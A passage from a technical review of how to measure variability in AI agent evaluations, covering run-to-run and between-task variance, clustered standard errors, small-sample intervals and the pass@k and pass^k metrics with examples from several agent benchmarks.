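For GPT-5.4, this gives a variance of 1.21² − 0.95² = 0.56 for the runs, or a standard deviation of 0.75 points. For Kimi, it gives 0.70² − 0.79² = −0.13. A variance cannot be negative, so at least one of the Kimi estimates must be inaccurate.

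Three repeats are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. With three scores, a 95% interval for the true value runs from about half the estimate to about six times it. Ma and colleagues conclude that both kinds of noise are small, but the true standard deviation for repeating the whole Kimi test could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4.4 points. They could learn more from the same data by counting how often the judge changed its verdict on each run, because that uses hundreds of comparisons instead of three totals.

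*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) similarly separated the variance due to models' responses from the variance due to judges, using questions about office documents and a panel of three judges. The responses contributed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as the judges. These ratios are rough because this study also had only three responses per model. Still, they suggest spending money on more responses before more judging, at least with a panel as consistent as that one.

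### Hosted services that change or fail

Most evaluators reach the model through a company's servers, and those servers can cause failures. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested coding assistants and reached several models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various hosts. Kimi K2.6 came last, with 28.1 points out of 100. The main problem found in the logs was a fault in how OpenRouter handled the model's tool calls. When the calls went through in the right format, the agent used its tools successfully.

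The team also tested GLM-5.1 on its own machines, where the model averaged 67.3 points, and through OpenRouter, where it scored 60.6. The gap is about seven times the standard deviation of the scores on the team's own machines, so it is unlikely to be ordinary variation between runs. Through OpenRouter, the agent passed more of the automatic checks (80.6% against 72.5%) but got worse marks from the language-model judge.

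The provider's speed can also affect the result, because an agent with a time limit completes fewer steps when responses are slow. Evaluators can avoid these problems by hosting a fixed copy of the model, but only if its weights are downloadable. Otherwise, they can at least alternate between the agents they are comparing, so that a change in the service affects all of them.

### The same office task, 0.80 and then 0.10

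In long tasks, runs that start the same way can end with very different scores. In SaaS-Bench, the set of office tasks described earlier, Shi and colleagues gave several models three attempts at processing an expense claim. Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 0.80 of the points, then 0.70, then 0.10. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 0.10 twice and then 0.70. On another task, about a workplace grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68.

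Shi and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to path dependence. An agent has to choose which application to open first, how to read an ambiguous form, and whether to retry a failed step or move on. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may have too few left for the rest of the job. In its best run, Sonnet failed to set up an event in a ticketing program but carried on with the parts of the job that didn't depend on it.

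The scoring adds to the effect, since one early mistake can fail several later checks. The team rules out the environment as a cause because it restored every application to the same state before each run, but this only makes the starting point identical. Real office software does some work in the background, so a page may have updated by the time the agent looks at it in one run but not in another.

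Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 on the expense claim in all three runs, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign of a fixed weakness. They may be right, in which case the agent's consistency shouldn't count in its favor. But an agent that does well in one run out of three on average would also fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

### Which tasks the variation comes from

A benchmark's total can be stable while many of its individual results change from run to run. Podivilov and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test points, made up of 16 coding tasks, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. The agent passed the automatic checks every time on 15 points and never on one. On the other 16, it sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

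Podivilov and colleagues say that the variation is concentrated in "a small set of unstable points", but that set is half the benchmark. The overall score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 out of 100. Failures on some points partly cancelled successes on others, and the automatic checks are only one of the six measures averaged in the score.

The unstable share was lower in a larger collection. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) reanalyzed three runs for each of 2,286 model-task pairs. The model always failed in 65.0% of the pairs, always succeeded in 12.5%, and had mixed results in 22.5%. These shares depend on how hard the tasks are for the models and on the number of runs. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five of five runs, so some of the 15 "always passed" points in AgentLens may be unstable too.

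The list of unstable tasks, which the agent passes in some runs and fails in others, is probably more useful to a developer than the total score. The agent has shown that it can do these tasks, so the developer can compare the logs of its successful and failed runs.

### Do longer runs vary more?

Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow with the length of a run, because an early difference can affect more later steps. They did not test this, and there are good reasons to doubt that it always holds.

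The chain of equal steps from the previous section gives a simple counterexample. If an agent passes each step 98% of the time, its success rate is 90% on a 5-step task, 50% on a 34-step task and 2% on a 200-step task. Results vary most from run to run at 34 steps. At 200 steps, the agent fails almost every time, so its results are very consistent.

Khanal and colleagues measured how much success rates differed between tasks, not between repeats of the same task, so their results don't test the claim. They gave ten models tasks that take people from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. For the strongest models, the ratio of the variance on long tasks to the variance on short ones was at least 2.37. But a strong model that solves nearly all the short tasks and about half of the long ones will have a high ratio even if every repeat gives the same result.

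Comparing the lengths of actual runs has a different problem, because failures can make a run longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Long runs may then look more variable because of those failures rather than because the task required more steps.

Agents also recover from early differences. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks. On about half of the tasks, a Llama model's runs had taken different actions by the second step. It still answered correctly 71.7% of the time on those tasks, compared with 85.8% on tasks where the runs diverged later. The early divergence may not have caused this gap, since harder tasks could cause both the divergence and the errors. Across the four models, agreement at the second step predicted success little better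 than chance.

Lee similarly found that when a model had both successes and failures on a task, its first choice of tool did not predict whether a run would succeed. The successful runs used a more typical set of tools than the failed ones, but the difference became detectable only about three quarters of the way through. The measure records only the names of the tools, so these results can't rule out a decisive early mistake, although Lee concludes that they do. In the Django example, both runs began with the same tool but directed it at different places.

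Length also can't explain why some agents vary far more than others on the same long task, as they did in MerchantBench's simulated year. To test the claim properly, an evaluator would need versions of the same task that require different numbers of steps, and enough repeats of each version to measure how much its results vary around their average.

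## Estimating an average score and its uncertainty

An evaluator who has run an agent many times usually wants to report one average score. That average depends partly on chance variation between runs of the same task. It also depends on which tasks were chosen, even if every run is perfectly repeatable.

### Two sources of variance

Suppose an evaluation has N tasks and K runs of each. The score of any one run is the sum of three parts:

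score = average over all tasks of this kind + this task's deviation + this run's deviation

The between-task variance is the variance of the second part, and the run-to-run variance is the variance of the third (averaged over tasks). Averaging K runs of a task divides the run-to-run variance by K, but it leaves the task's deviation alone, because that is the same in every run. Averaging over N independent tasks then divides everything by N:

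variance of the average = (between-task variance + run-to-run variance / K) / N

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives this formula for agents, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it for language-model tests in general. An evaluator who cares only about these particular N tasks can drop the between-task variance, because the tasks' deviations are then part of what the average is meant to measure. That leaves run-to-run variance / (K × N).

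Take an invented evaluation with 50 tasks, a between-task variance of 0.15 and a run-to-run variance of 0.10, for scores from 0 to 1. The standard error is the square root of the variance, here in percentage points:

| Runs per task | Standard error for other tasks of the kind | Standard error for these 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 5.5 | 0 |

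Running each of the 50 tasks five times instead of once more than halves the standard error of the average score for those tasks. But it reduces the standard error for other tasks by less than a fifth, and more runs of the same tasks cannot bring that error below 5.5 points. Running 250 different tasks once each takes the same number of runs, and the standard error for other tasks is then 3.2 points.

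An evaluator who wants to generalize beyond the tested tasks should therefore add tasks before adding runs per task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. With 400 runs in total, spreading them over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than spreading them over ten.

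Tasks can take a long time to build, though. TheAgentCompany's took about 17 hours each, while another run takes only computing time. More runs are also the right choice for a developer checking whether a change has broken anything on a fixed set of tasks. Some repeats are also necessary to estimate the two variances separately. For pass-or-fail scores, the variances always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate, and a single run of each task gives only this sum. In the example, p is 50% and the sum is 0.25.

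How much repeated runs help depends on the mix of tasks. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the run-to-run variance is 1/6 and the between-task variance is 1/12. Miller calculates that in this case, compared with one run of each task, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four runs by half, and unlimited runs by two thirds.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce run-to-run variance. Suppose each task is a true-or-false question that the model answers with one token. At temperature 0, the model always gets right the questions it used to get right more than half the time, and always gets the rest wrong. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce it.

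The software tests by Bjarnason and colleagues show how different the two standard errors can be. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 31.4% of 500 tasks, and its ten passes had a standard deviation of 1.0 points. The average of the ten therefore has a standard error of 1.0 / √10, or 0.3 points, for these tasks. For other tasks of the kind, the calculation takes three steps:

- run-to-run variance = 500 × 0.01² = 0.05
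- between-task variance = 0.314 × 0.686 − 0.05 = 0.165
- standard error = √((0.165 + 0.05/10) / 500) = 1.8 points

A single pass would have had a standard error of 2.1 points for other tasks, so nine more passes barely improved it.

An average score can be stable across repeated runs and still be imprecise. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information, ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times on the same 150 tasks. Between two runs, the score on a single task changed by 5.9 points on average, while the overall averages differed by at most 0.4 points. A difference of about that size is expected if the changes on the 150 tasks are independent (5.9 / √150 is 0.5). Because every run used the same tasks, these differences don't measure how far the average would move with 150 new ones.

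The formula also assumes that the tasks are drawn at random from the wider population. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, designers may choose tasks deliberately, and more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. Adding tasks does not remove every other source of uncertainty either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied leaderboards on which most models had run in only a few scaffolds. It estimates that even infinitely many similar tasks would improve the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the choice of scaffold would still affect which model ranked higher.

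### Runs of the same task resemble each other

Repeated runs of one task share whatever makes that task easy or hard for the agent, so five runs don't provide five independent pieces of evidence about other tasks. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) provides some of the clearest data on this. Its benchmark generates simulated scientific systems, called worlds, such as an ecosystem with hidden food stores. An agent runs experiments within a budget and submits a program that models the system. It solves the world if the program predicts the results of hidden experiments accurately enough.

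DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted all 80 worlds three times. Each solved 15 to 18 worlds per round, or about a fifth. An agent's later runs succeeded 70% of the time on worlds its first run had solved (49 of 70 runs) and 6% of the time on worlds its first run had failed (16 of 250). If the runs of a world were independent evidence, both rates would be about a fifth.

The *intraclass correlation* measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variance that is due to tasks:

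intraclass correlation = between-task variance / (between-task variance + run-to-run variance)

In the 50-task example, this ratio is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. It is also the correlation between two runs of the same task. For pass-or-fail results, it roughly equals the difference between the two percentages above, 70% − 6% = 0.64. Ji and colleagues calculate a ratio of 0.66 for DeepSeek and 0.69 for Gemini.

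The intraclass correlation also shows how much repeats are worth for generalizing to other tasks:

K runs of one task are worth K / (1 + (K − 1) × intraclass correlation) runs of different tasks

If the scores from repeated runs of a task have a correlation of 0.6, five runs of one task give about as much information about the average score as 1.5 runs of different tasks. They would be equivalent to five such runs at a correlation of 0 and to one at a correlation of 1.

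Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the intraclass correlation as a measure of an agent's consistency, and say that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. They ran each question 64 times and found that the two tended to rise together. On the hardest questions of GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% correctly with an intraclass correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with a correlation of 0.63.

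But the rule fails in simple cases. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, so its intraclass correlation is 1. Its developer then improves it until it solves every task 95% of the time. The correlation drops to 0, because no task is harder than any other, yet the new agent is far more dependable. (Mustahsan and colleagues do note that a low value may only mean that the tasks vary little in difficulty.)

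Something similar happened in *UNSATZ*. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the two strongest agents, repeated 20 of the worlds and had lower intraclass correlations, 0.45 and 0.55. Yet their later runs solved 85% of the cases that the first run had solved, so they repeated their successes more often than the weaker agents did. They also solved 30% of the cases that the first run had failed. The weaker agents' results were more consistent mainly because they consistently failed: DeepSeek failed 55 of the 80 worlds in all three runs, and Gemini failed 58. (Some of the stronger agents' variation may come from the hosting, since 34 of their 80 repeat runs moved to a different service when credit ran out.)

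The observed task averages still contain run-to-run noise, which the evaluator has to remove when estimating the correlation. In the 50-task example with five runs each, the averages would have a variance of about 0.17, and subtracting the noise variance of 0.10/5 gives the true between-task variance of 0.15. Mustahsan and colleagues' formula omits this subtraction, which makes little difference with 64 runs but more with five.

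Readers also need to check what "between" refers to. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) makes the correction, but it calculates the share of variance due to differences between agent configurations on one task. Mixing raw scores from several tasks would inflate that share, because differences between tasks would count as differences between configurations.

### Clustered errors and the bootstrap

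Pooling all N × K runs as if each were a separate task gives the wrong standard error. For 50 tasks with five runs each, the ordinary formula for a success rate, √(p(1 − p) / (N × K)), gives 3.2 points, which is too large for these tasks (2.0) and too small for other tasks (5.8). Mustahsan and colleagues recommend this pooled formula for confidence intervals, although another formula in the same paper separates the two variances correctly.

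*Clustered standard errors*, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, fix the problem by treating related results as a group. With each task's runs as one group, the calculation adds up each task's deviations from the overall average before squaring them:

clustered standard error = √(sum over tasks of (sum of the task's deviations)²) / total number of runs

Suppose an agent runs four tasks five times each and succeeds 5, 4, 1 and 0 times. The overall average is 0.5, so each success deviates from it by 0.5 and each failure by −0.5. The deviations sum to 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5 for the four tasks. The squares of these sums add up to 17, so the clustered error is √17 / 20, or about 0.21, while the pooled formula gives 0.11. If the ten successes were spread more evenly over the tasks, the deviations within each task would largely cancel and the clustered error would be smaller.

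Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors for repeated answers to the same question.

A *bootstrap* gets a similar result by simulation. The evaluator draws N tasks at random from the N in the test, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each task drawn, and calculates the average. After thousands of draws, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. For the four tasks above, the averages would have a standard deviation of 0.21, the same as the clustered standard error. Resampling individual runs instead would repeat the error of the pooled formula. To measure the uncertainty for these tasks only, the evaluator can keep every task and resample the runs within each.

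Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average of many questions. It is more useful for summaries such as a median, whose standard error has no simple formula. With very few tasks, both methods underestimate the standard error. Calculated directly from the four task averages (1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0), with a divisor of 3 instead of 4 in the variance, the standard error is 0.24.

Tasks can form groups too. The 80 worlds in *UNSATZ* come from 20 domains, such as ecology and spectroscopy, with four worlds in each. GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the worlds. When Ji and colleagues resampled the worlds within each domain, the 95% interval was 52.5% to 67.5%. When they resampled whole domains, it widened to 46.3% to 73.8%. The narrower interval applies to new worlds from the same 20 domains, and the wider one applies to worlds from new domains.

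Ji and colleagues also compared designs with about the same number of runs. The estimate of an agent's success rate would have 1.4 to 2.0 times as much variance with three runs on each of 27 worlds as with one run on each of 80 worlds.

### What BALROG's error bars assume

The appendix to BALROG, the collection of games described earlier, shows how pooling looks in a published table. In MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks in which a run scores 0 or 100, Paglieri and colleagues report 15.00 ± 5.65 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10.00 ± 4.74 for GPT-4o. They say that the errors come from five seeds per task. The ordinary formula for a success rate reproduces both figures if the total is 40 runs, which would mean eight tasks:

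- √(0.15 × 0.85 / 40) = 5.65 points
- √(0.10 × 0.90 / 40) = 4.74 points

Claude therefore succeeded in 6 of 40 runs and GPT-4o in 4. The formula assumes that the 40 runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. But no model solved the Quest or Boxoban tasks, so the chance of success clearly varied from task to task.

How much this matters depends on how the successes were spread across tasks. Suppose Claude's six successes came from two tasks, with three successes in five runs of each. The standard error would then be about 4.3 points for its average score on these eight tasks and 9.8 points for its average on similar tasks in general. The reported 5.65 is correct for neither. The 9.8 is itself a rough estimate because it is based on only eight tasks.

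The same arithmetic can show how many runs produced a published score. For BabyAI, a navigation game, the paper reports that the errors are based on 25 seeds for each of five tasks, or 125 runs. GPT-4o's score of 77.60 ± 3.73 is consistent with 125 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 68.00 ± 6.60 is consistent with 50, so the two models probably had different numbers of attempts.

### Small samples near 0% and 100%

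GPT-4o mini scored 0.00 ± 0.00 on NetHack in five runs with images. Five runs are too few to show that the agent would never make progress, as the error bar implies if taken literally.

The usual interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that the possible averages form a symmetrical bell curve, which is a good approximation for large samples. But when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, the averages can vary much more in one direction than the other. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so the standard error is zero whenever every run has the same result.

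A *Wilson interval* contains every true rate for which the observed result is within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is calculated from that true rate rather than from the observed rate. After no successes in ten runs, the interval includes a true rate of 20%, which has a standard error of 12.6 points, because the observed 0% is 1.6 standard errors away. It excludes a true rate of 30%, because 0% is then more than 1.96 standard errors away.

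A *Bayesian interval* starts from a description of what the evaluator believed before the test, often that every true rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. It updates this with the results and reports a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. The table shows all three intervals for ten runs:

| Successes in 10 runs | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 28% |
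| 1 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 2% to 41% |
| 5 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% | 23% to 77% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known success rates and 3 to 100 questions each. The usual 95% intervals contained the true rate too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. The exact intervals used earlier for AISI's network attacks contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are somewhat wide. For 3 successes in 10, the exact interval is 7% to 65% and the Wilson interval is 11% to 60%.

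A Wilson interval assumes independent results, so it suits one task run many times or many tasks run once each. Ji and colleagues use it for the second case in their main results. Treating 250 runs of 50 tasks as 250 independent results would repeat the pooling mistake.

### Borrowing information from other tasks

Bowyer and colleagues also tested grouped questions, and clustered standard errors failed in small samples there too. A *hierarchical model* worked better. It treats each task's success rate as a draw from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution and the individual rates together. The simulation favored this method because the data came from the same model that the method assumes. But when they tried data that did not match the assumed starting beliefs, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

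A simple version shows how tasks share information. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses it to estimate performance for subgroups. With tasks in place of subgroups, it becomes:

adjusted rate = overall average + w × (task's observed rate − overall average)

w = between-task variance / (between-task variance + run-to-run variance / K)

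In the 50-task example, w is 0.15/0.17 = 0.88 for five runs per task. If the overall average is 50% and the agent fails a task in all five runs, the adjusted rate for that task is 6%. If the agent runs the task only once and fails, w is 0.6 and the adjusted rate is 20%. The fewer runs a task has, the more its estimate depends on the other tasks.

This helps most when each task has few runs and the tasks are similar. Hardy and colleagues use a hierarchical model for leaderboards where many combinations of model and scaffold are missing. They work with the logarithm of the odds of success instead of the raw percentage, because ordinary approximations are especially misleading near 0% and 100%.

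*HSPR* (2026) estimates an agent's score on a software benchmark from its results on a small part of the tasks. It groups tasks that had the same pattern of results for earlier agents, then uses each observed result to help predict the others in its group. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks in about 276 groups, an average of about eight tasks per group. Grouping helps less on SWE-bench Verified, where the 500 tasks form 426 groups, because most tasks are alone in their group.

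However, a hierarchical model also pulls the estimates for truly exceptional tasks towards the average. If the agent in the example can never do the task it failed five times, the adjusted estimate of 6% is less accurate than the observed 0%. An evaluator who needs an accurate estimate for one particular task, such as a dangerous one, should run that task more times.

### Summarizing uneven scores

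A single number fully describes a success rate but not a set of progress scores. For example, in five attempts at a task with ten subgoals, an agent might reach 1, 2, 2, 4 and 10 of them.

| Summary | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.8 | How much does the agent achieve per run in the long term? |
| Median | 2 | How far does a typical run get? |
| Interquartile mean | 2.6 | How far do runs get, leaving out the best and worst quarters? |
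| Worst run | 1 | How badly did the worst of these five runs go? |
| All five scores | 1, 2, 2, 4, 10 | Can the agent finish, and do its runs fall into distinct groups? |

The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. A quarter of five runs is 1.25, so the 1 and the 10 drop out completely, and their neighbors each count as three quarters of a run. The mean is (0.75 × 2 + 2 + 0.75 × 4) / 2.5 = 2.6. This mean uses more of the data than the median but is unaffected by one extreme run.

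That stability can be a drawback. If the best run had reached five subgoals instead of ten, the agent would never have finished the task, but the median, the interquartile mean and the worst run would not change. Only the mean and the full list would.

The mean is the right summary when results add up, as money does. A firm that runs an agent a thousand times will earn about a thousand times the mean earnings per run, even if few runs are profitable. But when scores are this uneven, five runs give a very poor estimate of the mean. The standard error is 1.6 subgoals, and the usual interval would go from −0.7 to 8.3 subgoals, even though a score can't be negative.

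The worst run gives an owner some information about risk, but its score depends on the number of runs. Another run can lower the minimum but never raise it, so an agent with 20 runs will tend to look worse than an equally good one with five. Comparing worst runs is fair only when the agents have had the same number of runs.

A mean isn't finite if any of the scores is infinite. In *UNSATZ*, Ji and colleagues record a program's error as infinite if it diverges or fails to make a prediction. Every agent had at least two such failures on the 64 worlds without built-in randomness, so every mean error would be infinite. The paper therefore reports the median error and the number of invalid predictions. Both are necessary because Qwen 3.8 Max had a slightly lower median error than Grok 4.6 (0.276 against 0.301) but more invalid predictions (nine against three).

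*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* similarly gives separate figures for whether a run succeeds and for the score of successful runs. The same split would suit the original Vending-Bench, where one good run in five lifted Gemini 1.5 Flash's average above its starting money.

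## Success in any attempt and success in every attempt

An agent that succeeds in half of its runs may be good enough for some jobs but not others. A programmer can let it attempt a repair five times and keep a version that passes the tests. But an agent that rebooks airline passengers gets one attempt at each request, and every passenger expects it to work. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so evaluators also use the repeated runs to calculate how often at least one of several attempts succeeds and how often all of them do.

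### pass@k and pass^k

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p in each independent run, then in k runs:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

The metric pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks, and pass^k (read as "pass hat k") is the average probability that all k attempts succeed. At k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt at every task has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%.

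Researchers used pass@k for code generation, where automated tests can pick out a working program, before *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while it looks up and changes database records.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the customer will take whichever saves more but wants to hear both amounts. A run succeeds if the agent returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and mentions both $54.04 and $41.64. The simulated customer words the request differently in each run, but the correct outcome stays the same.

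GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, succeeded in about 61% of its retail runs, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

A successor to the benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), added telephone support, in which the simulated customer also has to act, for example by turning off airplane mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 49% of single attempts and GPT-4.1 in 34%. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers released τ³-bench in March 2026, with corrected tasks, voice conversations and a banking domain, and marked the original as outdated. Other benchmarks have adopted the measure. For example, CAR-bench, a 2026 agent competition, ranks entries in one track partly by pass^3.

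### Estimating both from the same runs

Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of these sets, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Five runs of a task form ten possible pairs. If three runs succeed, three pairs contain only successes and one contains only failures. For k = 2, the estimated probability is therefore 30% that every attempt succeeds and 90% that at least one does. The evaluator then averages each estimate over all tasks.

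These estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many repeated studies they average to the true value. Any set of k runs contains only successes with probability p^k, so the expected share of all-success sets is also p^k.

A simpler formula, (c/n)^k, gives 36% for the same example. Its estimates are too high on average because the same successful run can be counted more than once.

### Eight successes in ten runs

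The two formulas can differ substantially when k is close to n. With eight successes in ten runs, only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contains only successes, so the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. The simple formula gives 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

The table shows what each formula reports for an agent whose true success rate is 80%, so that its true pass^8 is 16.8%.

| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate | Simple formula |
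|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |

The unbiased estimate averages the true value of 16.8% across studies, but only because occasional estimates of 100% offset the many near zero. The simple formula happens to give the true value when a study observes eight successes, but its average across studies is 28.7%.

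Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise in the unbiased estimate but doesn't remove the bias in the simple one. Over 100 such tasks, the unbiased average would typically be within about 3 points of the true value of 16.8%, while the simple average would settle near 28.7%.

Running a single task many more times than k makes the estimate less sensitive to the result of any one run. For k = 8, 32 successes in 40 runs give an unbiased estimate of 13.7% for the chance that all k runs succeed, and 33 successes raise it only to 18.1%.

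Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) use the same example of eight successes in ten runs in *AgentWorld*, a framework that tests agents on simulated users with different personalities. They say the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience is only 2.2%. That would be true if the users' eight runs were drawn, without repeats, from the ten recorded runs. But future users get new runs, and if the true success rate is 80%, the chance that all eight go well is 16.8%.

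Ten runs leave the true success rate uncertain. The Wilson interval for eight successes in ten is 49% to 94%, which corresponds to a pass^8 between 0.3% and 63%. An evaluator who initially considered every rate equally likely would put the chance of succeeding in all of the next eight runs at 17%. The 2.2% estimate is valid as part of an average over many tasks, but it is a poor forecast for a single task.

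The instability also affects the framework's own results, which come from 16 repeats per combination of task and personality. On a task about refund eligibility, pass^1 ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 across personalities and pass^8 from 0.23 to 0.50. The low and high ends of these ranges correspond to 14 and 15 successes in 16 runs, so one failed run accounts for the whole difference in pass^8.

### The same average on different tasks

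A published success rate is not enough to calculate pass@k or pass^k, because both depend on how the successes are spread over the tasks. In the software tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%. The table compares its other results with two extreme agents that have the same average success rate.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
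| Equal odds on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Always solves 34.4% of tasks, never the rest | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

The real agent lies between the extremes. In five attempts, it can be expected to solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, 37.4% sometimes, and 47.1% never. Retries therefore help it much less than one would expect from the average, but it is also far more dependable on the tasks it is good at.

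For k = 2, the effect of these differences has a simple form:

pass^2 = (pass@1)² + between-task variance

An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task and an agent that always solves half the tasks and always fails the rest both succeed half the time, but their pass^2 scores are 25% and 50%. The difference comes from the variance in success rate between tasks, which is 0 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second.

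The chance that all k attempts succeed also depends on whether they are at the same task. GPT-4o's pass^8 of about 25% in the retail tests is the chance that it handles one randomly chosen request correctly eight times. If eight customers each bring a different randomly chosen request, and the agent handles a single request correctly 61% of the time, the chance that it serves them all correctly is 0.61^8, or 1.9%. A shop should expect its customers to bring different requests, so pass^k can overstate how dependable the agent would be for them.

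### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, provide unusually detailed data on current models. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks in retail, travel booking, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and HR support at a consulting firm. As in τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated user and a program checks the final state of the database. Any missing or extra change counts as a failure. The team ran 18 models 20 times on every task, and these are seven of them:

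| Model | pass@1 | Tasks solved at least once in 20 | Tasks solved 20 times in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same success rate, but Kimi succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 80% of the tasks, compared with 25% for Astra. Among the 18 models, Kimi ranks first and Astra eleventh at solving a task at least once, while Astra ranks second at solving a task every time. Kimi is the better choice for someone who can check the results and try again, and Astra is better for someone who needs the same request to work every time.

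Trying again is harder in this setting than in programming, because the owner first has to notice the failure. In a sample of 79,853 failed runs, 67% ended with a normal closing message, had changed something in the database, and showed no error in the last tool response. The owner may also have to undo the damage, since 43% of the failed runs left behind an unintended extra change. Without a good checker and a way to restore the database, the owner cannot achieve the success rates reported for solving a task at least once.

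The last column of the table is the unbiased estimate of pass^20, since k equals n. Li and colleagues report the simple formula instead, because the unbiased estimate counts a task as zero if the agent failed it even once, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. For GPT-5.4, the simple formula gives 30.6% instead of 25.2%. But Claude Opus 5's published score is 47.53%, which is the share of tasks it solved every time (241 of 507). The simple formula should give a slightly higher result, so the two published scores probably come from different formulas. The order of the seven models is the same either way.

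A large k also makes the result very sensitive to faults in the test. If the simulated user spoils 5% of the runs, even a perfect agent will pass all 20 runs of a task only 36% of the time (0.95^20). In an audit of the simulated user's follow-up messages, two language-model judges flagged 10.4% of the messages to GPT-5.4 as unsupported by the task's facts, compared with 1.7% of those to Opus 5. Human reviewers often disagreed with these flags, and an unsupported message doesn't necessarily spoil a run. Still, some of the gap in the last column may come from the simulated user rather than the agents.

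### Measuring consistency apart from accuracy

Both measures depend on how often the agent succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted to measure repeatability separately. They define:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2 × success rate on the task − 1)²

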